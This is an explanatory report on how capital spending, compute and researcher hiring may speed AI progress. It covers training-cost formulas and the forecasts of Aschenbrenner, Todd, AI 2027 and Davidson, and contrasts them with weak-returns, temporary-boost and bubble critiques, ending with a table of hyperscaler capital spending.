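# Capital spending and the inflow of talent as accelerants of AI progress

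## How money becomes a more capable AI model

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) improve their systems largely by spending money, most of it on computing power and much of the rest on researchers and training data. Some forecasters argue that the current surge in spending will speed the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Others expect weak returns, or a burst of progress that fades once spending levels off. Both views depend on the steps between a payment and a finished model, and money can be wasted at most of them.

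### Chips, buildings and power

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this many times. Training takes an enormous number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. "Compute" means the computing power available for training, experiments and running the finished models.

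Companies get compute by filling data centers with specialized chips, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google also designs its own. Spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment, is called capital expenditure, or capex. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that a complete server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips, and that the network joining the servers multiplies that cost by 1.23. A cluster therefore costs about twice as much as its chips, excluding the building. These ratios are based on hardware from 2023 and earlier.

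Clusters differ in the age and make of their chips, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The unit suits training better than running models, where how fast a chip can fetch data from memory often matters more. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, therefore uses memory bandwidth instead for the chips that run automated research agents.

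Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable general AI models, often do not own the machines they train on. According to the research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers. Some of these providers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies that build data centers at scale (chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta). Others are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are smaller, often debt-financed companies that rent out AI chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies that own huge amounts of computing hardware and decide how much of it the lab gets.

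A cloud company's capital spending and an AI lab's compute budget often pay for the same chips. The cloud company pays for the data center up front, and the lab then pays rent by the hour for years. Adding the two amounts would count those chips twice.

### What a lab does with its compute

Long before a lab starts the final training run, which produces the released version of a model, its researchers run experiments at various scales to learn which ideas work, generate synthetic data (training material that existing models write), and train models that the company never releases. Research compute covers all of this work and the final run. The remaining compute goes to inference, which means running a trained model for customers or inside the company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports this result for all three companies it examined.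 The paper matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, because labs pay for the research some months before they release a model.

Spending on the experiments differs from spending on the final run because it produces knowledge. That knowledge is mainly algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a lab doubles its chips and over the same period finds methods that need half as many operations for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

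Money also pays for the people who run the experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their pay in company shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing each of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra). Computing hardware made up 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers inferred working time from contributor lists in published papers and pay from general salary data. The newest of the models dates from 2023.

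Their accounts leave out training data, the remaining thing labs spend money on. Labs pay experts to write and grade answers, license archives from publishers, and buy reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated task with an automatic score, in which a model learns by trial and error. For example, the model might have to repair a broken program and be scored on whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. Environments also increase demand for compute because the model has to attempt each task many times.

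### What a training run costs

Denain and Wu convert between FLOP and dollars with a formula that needs only three other numbers:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the number of operations per second the manufacturer states, and utilization is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. Multiplying peak speed by utilization and by 3,600, the seconds in an hour, gives the useful operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by that number gives the chip-hours it needs, and multiplying the chip-hours by the price of one gives the cost in dollars.

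The formula also works in reverse, converting a budget into a quantity of compute. One example is a budget of $500 million spent at $2 per chip-hour, with 25% utilization, on chips that peak at 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), about the speed of an H100.

- $500 million at $2 an hour rents 250 million chip-hours.
- Each chip-hour delivers 1e15 × 0.25 × 3,600 = 9e17 FLOP.
- Together they come to 2.25e26, or roughly 2e26 FLOP.

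For scale, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. A lab would need about 116,000 chips running at once to finish the example run in 90 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, multiplies that by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overhead. With those multipliers, the run would need about 160 megawatts, close to what 125,000 average American homes use.

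Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the token forwards through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The example budget of 2e26 FLOP would therefore train a model with a trillion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens, or one half that size on twice as much text. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Experiments on what researchers call scaling laws have found that performance improves as parameters and training data grow, and increasing either takes more compute.

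The answer is proportional to each assumption except price, to which it is inversely proportional. The table varies these assumptions over the ranges that Denain and Wu use for ordinary training.

| Change to the example | Compute for $500 million (in units of 1e26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| Price of $1.50 an hour | 3.00 |
| Price of $3.00 an hour | 1.50 |
| Utilization of 35% | 3.15 |
| Utilization of 15% | 1.35 |
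| Faster, 8-bit arithmetic (about 1.5e15 FLOP per second) | 3.40 |
| $1.50 an hour and 35% | 4.20 |
| $3.00 an hour and 15% | 0.90 |

The same budget thus covers a more than fourfold range without any assumption that looks unreasonable.

Two dollars an hour was a low price for an H100 by late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave the $2.74 figure for completed rentals from neoclouds in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95. At that price, $500 million buys about 1.5e26 FLOP. EconoTimes is a small outlet and the measures are not comparable with each other, but they are all above $2. A lab with a large contract from an earlier year may well pay less than any of them. Nvidia's newer B200 rented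 for $9.52, so it would have to do more than three times as much useful work per hour as an H100 to be the better buy.

Utilization is harder to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Denain and Wu chose a lower range, 15% to 35%, because the Chinese companies in their study used the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume even lower utilization for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 10%, the example budget would buy only 9e25 FLOP. Runs that rely heavily on reinforcement learning therefore cost much more per operation than the simple example implies, though how much more is uncertain.

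The 1e15 figure for chip speed refers to arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Developers who train with less precise 8-bit numbers get about 50% more operations from the same chip. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its operation counts for precision, so two runs with equal FLOP counts may not be equivalent.

An owner pays no rent, and needs a different price. The chips lose value as better ones come out, and Cottier and colleagues charge each run with the value lost while it lasts:

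cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 is the yearly loss in orders of magnitude, so a chip keeps about 72% of its price after one year. Every $10,000 of hardware costs its owner about 37 cents an hour, plus electricity. By this method, GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, but the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy. A company has to raise the $800 million, or rent from one that has, before it can start the run. When the run ends, the owner still has most of the hardware's value left for other work. Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average.

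### Where money leaks away or waits

Some of the money becomes the supplier's gross profit. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) put Nvidia's gross margin at 74.8%, so about $25 of every $100 that customers paid covered the cost of the products. Part of the other $75 pays for the design of the next chips, which contributes to AI progress less directly. Higher prices can also absorb new money without adding any chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She has an incentive to tell investors this. If she is right, those customers paid more for the same compute, and the assumption by Cottier and colleagues that chips steadily lose value did not hold for those chips.

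There is also a lead time between committing money and having working compute. A chip needs a building, a power supply and cooling before it can run, and newer chips may come out while it waits. The research arm of S&P Global Energy estimated in late 2026 that the world would need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-center capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers it expected manufacturers to ship.

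Once the compute works, its owner may use it for something other than developing more capable models. Google and Meta divide their fleets between their frontier labs, other AI applications and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Labs also split their chips between research and serving customers, although revenue from those customers can pay for research later. Some research compute is lost when jobs fail, chips stand idle between runs, and staff stop to look for errors. Denain and Wu point out that, because of these losses, a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer actual operations than a dollar spent on final training.

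Money spent on people and data can be partly lost in ways that no formula for compute includes. Higher pay may attract new people to the field, or it may only move existing researchers between labs at higher salaries. Several labs may each pay for much the same data. What one company learns from costly experiments also spreads through publications, rumors and copying of a released model's behavior, so a rival can repeat the result for less. This reduces the first company's advantage, but the knowledge is not lost to the field as a whole.

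The last gap is between compute and capability. Doubling compute may not double the improvement, and a company may have bought more chips than current methods can use well. The result can be a compute overhang, a surplus of computing power that later methods could exploit quickly. Spending that looks wasted one year may therefore pay off in a later one, if the chips still work and are not obsolete.

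## The view that capital and talent will bring transformative AI sooner

Most forecasters who think money will speed up AI write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define by what a system can do. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay series by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, defines AGI as a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Benjamin Todd makes a more cautious case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which he updated in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Both expect AGI to transform the economy, largely because it could take over AI research.

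Their argument has much in common with the compute forecast in AI 2027 and with a model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. None of these authors numbers the steps, but the shared reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Companies spend more on AI every year.
2. The money becomes working compute.
3. More compute and more researchers make models more capable.
4. More capable models earn more revenue.
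5. That revenue, and the hope of more, pays for a larger round of spending.

The last step leads back to the first, so the process can sustain itself as long as every step works. The authors differ on which step they trust most.

### How much time the money saves

The compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Todd attributes a factor of 2.5 to higher spending, 1.3 to faster chips and another 1.3 to chips better adapted to AI work, which multiply to about 4.2. On this breakdown, compute would have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year if spending had stayed flat.

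Training compute grows a hundredfold in a little over three years at 4.2 times a year, and in almost nine years at 1.7 times a year. The growth in spending therefore saves five or six years, but only if developers increase their spending about nineteenfold over the three years. The estimate is crude because it ignores improvements in algorithms and assumes chips would have improved just as fast without the extra money, although chip designers fund new designs from their sales.

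Aschenbrenner makes the same point by comparing the growth of training compute with Moore's law, the trend of improvement in computer chips. He estimates that chips improved by a factor of 10 to 30 per decade even in the best years of Moore's law. Training compute has grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which comes to a factor of 100,000 per decade. He credits the difference mainly to investment.

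Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms contribute about as much as growth in compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year while compute triples, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Todd gets twelvefold by the same method. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and he likens the resulting gain in ability to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and so a similar jump in ability. He adds what he calls "unhobbling", changes that bring out abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use a computer.

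His forecast of AGI by 2027 is weakest here, because it assumes that trend lines will continue and that each order of magnitude will bring as much progress as the last. He concedes that developers might run out of useful training text, which could stall progress, but he guesses that they will find a way around the problem.

Labs need researchers to find better algorithms. Aschenbrenner argues that labs have a strong incentive to pay for them, since a threefold gain in efficiency is worth tens of billions of dollars given what the largest clusters cost. If a lab owns a $30 billion cluster and its staff find a method that needs a third of the compute, the cluster can do what would otherwise have taken $90 billion of hardware. Todd is more cautious about the effect of hiring. He argues that each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant rate of progress needs an exponentially growing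 research workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, though not all of them do research. If Todd is right, much of the inflow of talent only keeps algorithmic progress from slowing, and the inflow would have to speed up to make progress faster.

### Turning money into chips

The AI 2027 forecast, by Romeo Dean, gives the most detail on how spending becomes compute. Starting from what factories can make, Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He attributed a factor of 1.65 a year to chip production and 1.35 to better chips. He expected production to be limited mainly by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by the supply of fast memory.

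In his forecast, the leading lab's compute grows 3.4 times a year, or 40 times in all by December 2027. The world's stock of compute rises tenfold over that period, and the lab's share of it rises about fourfold as the lab crowds out other users. So a good part of what the lab gains from its money is a larger share of chips that would have existed anyway. That still speeds up frontier research if the other users were using the chips for something else.

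Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that companies' willingness to spend was no longer the main limit on the largest training clusters. Developers were struggling to find sites with enough electricity. This is a problem for the claim that money accelerates progress, since extra spending may then only raise prices. He argued that supply would follow. He calculated that American natural gas could power even a cluster of 100 gigawatts, and said the obstacles were mostly permits and climate commitments. He worried more that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, might not try to expand fast enough, since it was planning for AI demand to grow only 50% a year.

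### How revenue pays for the next round

The loop starts when a company orders chips. It builds a cluster, trains a model and sells access to it before it learns whether the order was worth the money. By then it has to decide on the next, larger order.

Aschenbrenner argues that every tenfold increase in investment up to 2024 had paid off. He estimated that the cluster for GPT-4 cost about $500 million, against reported revenue of billions of dollars a year for Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's own revenue had doubled in six months, reaching an annual rate of $2 billion in February 2024. If that pace continued, he suggested, one large technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. To check that this was plausible, he calculated that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, it would bring in about $140 billion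 a year. He thought the big technology companies would then each invest hundreds of billions more, borrowing on a huge scale. A still larger potential market is the tens of trillions of dollars that the world pays white-collar workers each year.

He also says the boom is "investment-led" and that spending will outpace revenue. Dean's projections for a leading lab modeled on OpenAI show how large that gap could be. The last column below divides each year's revenue by the next year's compute bill.

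| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Share of next year's compute cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | 25% |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | 35% |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | |

In the AI 2027 figures, the lab's revenue overtakes its compute cost for the same year in 2026. But a lab that commits to its compute a year ahead would still have less than half of the money in hand, even before paying staff or buying data. Shareholders, lenders or a cloud company would have to advance the rest, and they will do so only if they expect the growth to continue.

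Todd puts more weight on revenue than the others do. He calls it the benchmark that is hardest to game, because companies rarely keep paying for a product that doesn't help them. By his count, frontier AI companies together earned about $100 billion a year in late 2026, and their revenue had grown more than threefold a year for over four years. He therefore thinks the industry can already afford a $10 billion training run. If the trend held, revenue would reach about $10 trillion around 2030, a little under a tenth of today's world economy, and he argues that systems earning that much would be close to AGI.

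The extrapolation is weaker evidence than the revenue itself because it assumes that the loop keeps working. Todd describes how it might fail. Models could become excellent at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and much of programming, but stay poor at long, ill-defined work. Customers would then run out of new things to buy, free models would catch up and reduce profit margins, and labs would find it much harder to raise money for the next round.

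### A shortcut through AI research

A second loop does not depend on customers. If models can do AI research, a lab can use them to develop their successors. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The most dramatic forecasts come from this loop. Spending matters to it mainly because it lets a lab build models capable of research sooner and supplies the chips for experiments.

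Davidson's model, a study of what he calls "takeoff" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out this reasoning in equations. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Effective compute in the model is a product:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in chip design and software research, which raises the second and third terms. Investors also raise the first term as they see what AI can do. Davidson's crucial assumption is that some amount of effective compute is enough for AI to do every cognitive task. Anyone who thinks today's methods lack something that compute can't supply will reject that assumption and the model's timing. Aschenbrenner cites Davidson's work to support his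 own view that automated research could accelerate itself.

The two loops compete for chips. In the AI 2027 scenario, the share of the leading lab's compute used to serve customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, while the share used for research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. Dean describes these shares as a best guess. The lab's total compute grows so much that the amount serving customers still rises from about 75,000 H100-equivalents to 2 million, so revenue can keep climbing. A lab whose compute grew more slowly would face a harder choice between earning money now and doing research that might pay off later.

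Todd presents this as a race. Models have to earn enough to fund the next round of training before it becomes unaffordable, and they have to start contributing to research before labs run out of people to hire. He expects the outcome to become clear between about 2028 and 2032, when he thinks growth in chips and staff will be slowing. He puts the chance of transformative effects within the next few years at very roughly 40%, and says his estimate can move by 25 points from one day to the next.

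### Spending as a cause and spending as a sign

The argument so far treats spending as a cause of AI progress, since chips and researchers make models better whatever the buyers believe. Some people also treat the spending as evidence. They reason that executives at these companies see unreleased models and internal research, so if they are willing to bet hundreds of billions of dollars, they probably know that something very large is coming. This argument could fail even if the causal one holds.

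Executives' stated reasons for spending weaken this view. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk for his company than overinvesting, and that Alphabet could use spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in moving too slowly.

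A company that thinks this way will build even if it considers transformative AI unlikely. Let p be the probability that AI becomes enormously valuable soon. Let U be what the company loses in that case by having built too little, and O what it loses otherwise by having built too much. Building makes sense when

p × U > (1 − p) × O, or equivalently p > O ÷ (U + O)

If being left behind would cost nine times as much as overbuilding, the company should build whenever p is above 10%. Its spending then shows only that its managers put the chance above 10%, not whether they put it at 15% or 90%. The ratio of nine is illustrative, but Pichai's remark about spare capacity suggests that O is fairly small for Alphabet. A neocloud that has borrowed to buy chips has no search business to use the surplus capacity, so its spending might be better evidence of what its managers believe, unless they are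 mostly risking the lenders' money.

Large spending doesn't require a belief in AGI. To support his investment forecast, Aschenbrenner cites the chipmaker AMD, which predicted in 2023 that the market for AI chips would reach $400 billion by 2027. He remarks that AMD surely takes AGI much less seriously than he does. AMD's prediction helps his claim that the money will come, but it also shows that people can forecast such sums while expecting only a profitable technology.

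The companies' bets also aren't independent of each other. According to PitchBook figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*, Nvidia has backed nearly one in three AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) founded since 2023, and these make up about 60% of the group's combined value. When a startup buys Nvidia chips with money Nvidia helped provide, an observer shouldn't count the investment and the purchase as two separate judgments about the future.

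Neither Aschenbrenner's argument nor Todd's relies on investors being right. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that the market was badly wrong and that analysts expected far too little growth from Nvidia, and he hinted that its shares still had a long way to rise. Todd opens with confident predictions from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then says he thinks they are too optimistic and turns to compute, algorithms and revenue instead.

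The motive for the spending matters less to the causal argument, because a chip bought out of fear of a rival trains a model as well as one bought out of conviction. But it does affect how long the spending lasts. If each company builds mainly because the others do, a cut by one makes it easier for the rest to cut too, and the loop could lose its funding without any change in what the models can do.

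## Three contrary views: weak returns, a temporary boost, and a bubble

The loop of spending, better models and higher revenue can break in three places. Extra money may buy too little capability. The growth in money and people may reach a limit before AI can take over the research. Or customers may never pay enough to cover what investors put in. Critics of the accelerant view often combine these objections, but any one could be true even if the others were false.

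### Weak returns

The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out the weak-returns argument in detail. He starts from a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, which relates a model's compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he points out that the law's graphs hide how little the loss moves. On one of them it falls by half, from 6 to 3, while compute rises a millionfold. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, the law becomes

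compute = k × accuracy^20

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Doubling the compute improves accuracy by only 3.5%. Better algorithms make k about three times smaller each year, by the estimate Ord uses, but they leave the exponent of 20 alone.

That matters less than it sounds, because k shrinking threefold every year helps as much as the budget tripling every year. At Todd's growth rates from the previous section, with compute growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the loss would halve in about 5.5 years. With flat spending, it would take about 8.5 years. So even under Ord's law, growth in spending would bring that forward by about three years, but developers would have to be spending about 150 times as much at the end of the 5.5 years as at the start.

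Returns also depend heavily on how loss relates to useful ability. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By Ord's formula, a step of that size cuts the loss by only a fifth, yet GPT-4 was clearly much better than GPT-3. Ord agrees, but says one would hope for a visible difference after multiplying resources by 70. He thinks progress has been impressive per year but poor per dollar.

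Since 2024 labs have relied more on two other uses of compute. One is reinforcement learning, and the other is letting a model write out longer reasoning before it answers, which uses more inference. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), works out exchange rates between these and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text:

- On OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a hard high-school mathematics test from about 20% to 80%.
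- The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take about 10,000 times more of it.
- Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more pre-training, roughly one step between GPT models.
- Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so one such step would take about a million times more of it.

The early gains required little extra compute because labs started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had reached that point. Longer reasoning has a different drawback because the lab pays for it every time someone uses the model,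 but pays for training only once.

Ord read these rates off a handful of charts, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Progress also continued after Ord wrote. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard set of mathematics problems, in September 2026. That doesn't refute Ord, because he had said in February, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. He also said that reinforcement learning works only on abilities with checkable results, so benchmarks may overstate progress elsewhere. Overall, he guesses that the boost from scaling compute will halve, which would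 make good researchers matter more, though he doesn't rule out new methods that restore that boost.

Other critics think the money is going into the wrong kind of system. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks pick up statistical patterns without reasoning reliably, and that developers need to combine them with other methods. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed in 2022 that no amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could easily answer a question about this, and Todd reports that LeCun now expects AGI in "several years".

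A more general argument, about learning speed, doesn't depend on LeCun's failed example. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, equates general intelligence with learning fast. Its example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which learned more than 2,500 times more slowly than a human. People could study how it played and find ways to beat it, while it stayed the same. Scale can make up for slow learning where a system can practice many times, as in games and much of programming. It helps less in a job that offers a few dozen examples a year.

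If that is right, today's spending keeps improving performance on tasks that labs can simulate but doesn't produce a system that can learn an unfamiliar job. Ord adds, however, that the human mind shows much more efficient learning is possible, and that someone who discovers how to do it could apply it at once to the data centers already built. The spending would then pay off late, as a compute overhang.

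### A temporary boost

The temporary-boost argument accepts that money speeds up AI and denies that it can go on doing so at the present rate. Todd includes it in his own case for AGI. It has three steps:

1. A steady rate of progress needs exponentially more compute and research work.
2. Both can keep growing at about current rates until at least 2028, but not much beyond 2030.
3. So by about 2030, either AI does enough of the research to keep progress going, or progress slows.

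The argument depends mostly on step 2, and one version of that step concerns money. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, also an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes a forecaster who says the price of a training run rose about 300-fold in five years. Another such rise would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thinks technology companies couldn't afford. Todd thinks fast-growing revenue could make such sums affordable, and he sees chip production as the harder limit. AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling their growth would depend on how fast the company can build new factories.

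Three Epoch AI publications put the limits at similar dates. *AI 2030* (2025) forecasts that exponential growth in compute and investment will probably last until 2030. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that within a few years the leading labs could have no more compute to take over from other users. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that longer construction times could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

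Hiring has a similar limit. If OpenAI kept growing its staff at the rate it has since 2021, it would have 30,000 employees in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033, and it isn't clear where so many capable researchers would come from.

Progress need not stop suddenly. As Epoch AI points out, if spending stayed flat, the stock of compute would still grow for years, chips would keep improving, and labs could still develop new models with a fixed amount of compute. But the slowdown matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose each further order of magnitude of effective compute is equally likely to be enough for transformative AI. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by about 4.3 orders of magnitude in four years. If growth then fell to twofold a year (a made-up figure), the next 4.3 would take 14 years. Transformative AI would be about three and a half times as likely to arrive in any one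 of the first four years as in any one of the next 14.

The argument is therefore compatible with the accelerant view. Todd and a skeptic can agree on all three steps and disagree only about which outcome in step 3 is likelier. Todd thinks the chance of AGI by 2035 is above 50%. The skeptic expects the inputs to stop multiplying before AI can do the research itself, so the boom only brings forward progress that would have come more slowly without it. It is also uncertain when the window will end. Todd observes that every year or two, just as an older method seemed to run out, a new one has come along, such as training models to reason. Another could keep progress going even if compute grew more slowly.

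### A bubble

People who call the boom a bubble argue that customers will not pay enough to cover the investment, and that investors will eventually notice and stop funding it. They can argue this without predicting how good the models will become.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. The company has to clear about $26 billion a year after other costs. If electricity, staff and other costs take half of its revenue, it needs about $53 billion a year in sales. If the chips are worthless after three years, it needs about $80 billion. If it buys more chips the following year, it needs additional revenue to cover those too.

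Proponents of the accelerant view reply that larger clusters create their own revenue. OpenAI has published a pair of graphs in support of this, showing its compute and its revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue. For that to be true, revenue would have to rise in direct proportion to compute, although accuracy rises only as the twentieth root of compute, and that proportion would have to hold while competition, customers and training methods changed. He thinks it more likely that OpenAI's rising revenue determines how much compute it can afford. In that case, a company can't count on larger clusters to bring in the revenue it needs.

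The cost of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is another reason for doubt. The research organization METR measures an agent by the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used one of METR's charts to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. At their most economical, they ranged from 40 cents to $40 an hour. On the longest tasks OpenAI's o3 could manage, about an hour and a half, it cost $350 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. If the best results continue to cost that much, customers will adopt agents later than METR's trend suggests. Ord warns that the chart may overstate OpenAI's costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found, however, that cost relative to human cost had not risen across successive frontier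 models.

*Agent economics*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, combines agents' costs with their unreliability. In its simplest form the reasoning goes like this. If an agent has an even chance of failing in every h hours of work, it finishes a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/h), so a customer pays for 2^(t/h) attempts on average. With an hourly cost of c for the agent and w for a person, the agent is cheaper only while

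t < h × log₂(w ÷ c)

An agent that costs a hundredth as much as a person is worth using on tasks up to about 6.6 times h in length. Halving its price adds one h to that limit, while doubling its reliability doubles it. The formula assumes that a failed agent starts again from scratch and that the risk of failure stays constant. Ord has since accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the risk falls as a task goes on, so the true limit is probably less strict.

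### Where the views part

Weak returns could cause a bubble, as the example of unreliable agents shows, but one can also form when returns are strong. If rivals and free models push prices down to the cost of running a model, customers get most of the benefit and investors lose money while AI improves quickly. Weak returns don't guarantee a bubble either. Ord allows that a small gain in accuracy could bring a large gain in income, for instance if it let a model replace workers, and profits could then pay for the next run. The limits behind the temporary-boost argument, scarce factories and people, would apply even if every dollar had earned a good return.

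One person can hold several of these views at once. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He imagines that a burst bubble might have wiped out today's leading companies by 2035, but he also takes seriously the possibility that transformative AI comes within a few years.

In the table, "either" means that the view is compatible with both answers. The temporary-boost column gives the skeptic's position, because Todd leaves the last question open.

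| Question | Money accelerates AI | Weak returns | Temporary boost | Bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do far more compute and more researchers make models much more capable? | Yes | No, or only at steeply rising cost | Yes | Either |
| Does new money become working frontier compute within a few years? | Yes | Either | Yes, until about 2030 | Either |
| Will customers pay enough to keep investors willing? | Yes, until transformative AI arrives | Either | Yes, until about 2030 | No |
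| Can spending and hiring keep multiplying after about 2030? | Yes, unless transformative AI has already arrived | Either | No | No, because investors pull out |
| Will AI take over enough research before the growth in money and people ends? | Yes, for the fastest forecasts | No | No | No |

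## How large the spending is, and how it compares with earlier forecasts

The case for acceleration starts with companies spending more on AI every year, and so far they have. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $155 billion on capital projects in 2023. As of October 2026, they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year, more than four and a half times as much. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both forecast a boom but probably still underestimated it. How much they underestimated it depends on what one counts, because company totals include warehouses and ordinary servers but leave out some of the hardware the companies rent.

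### Four companies' capital spending

Charles Fitzgerald has tracked the big cloud companies' capital spending for ten years on his blog, Platformonomics. The table uses his figures, which add finance leases to direct purchases. A finance lease is a rental contract so similar to a purchase that accountants treat the equipment as if the company had bought it with borrowed money.

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
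|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 41 | 28 | 155 |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 39 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 118 | 72 | 416 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 79 | 51 | 45 | 35 | 210 |
| Full year 2026, guidance in October | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

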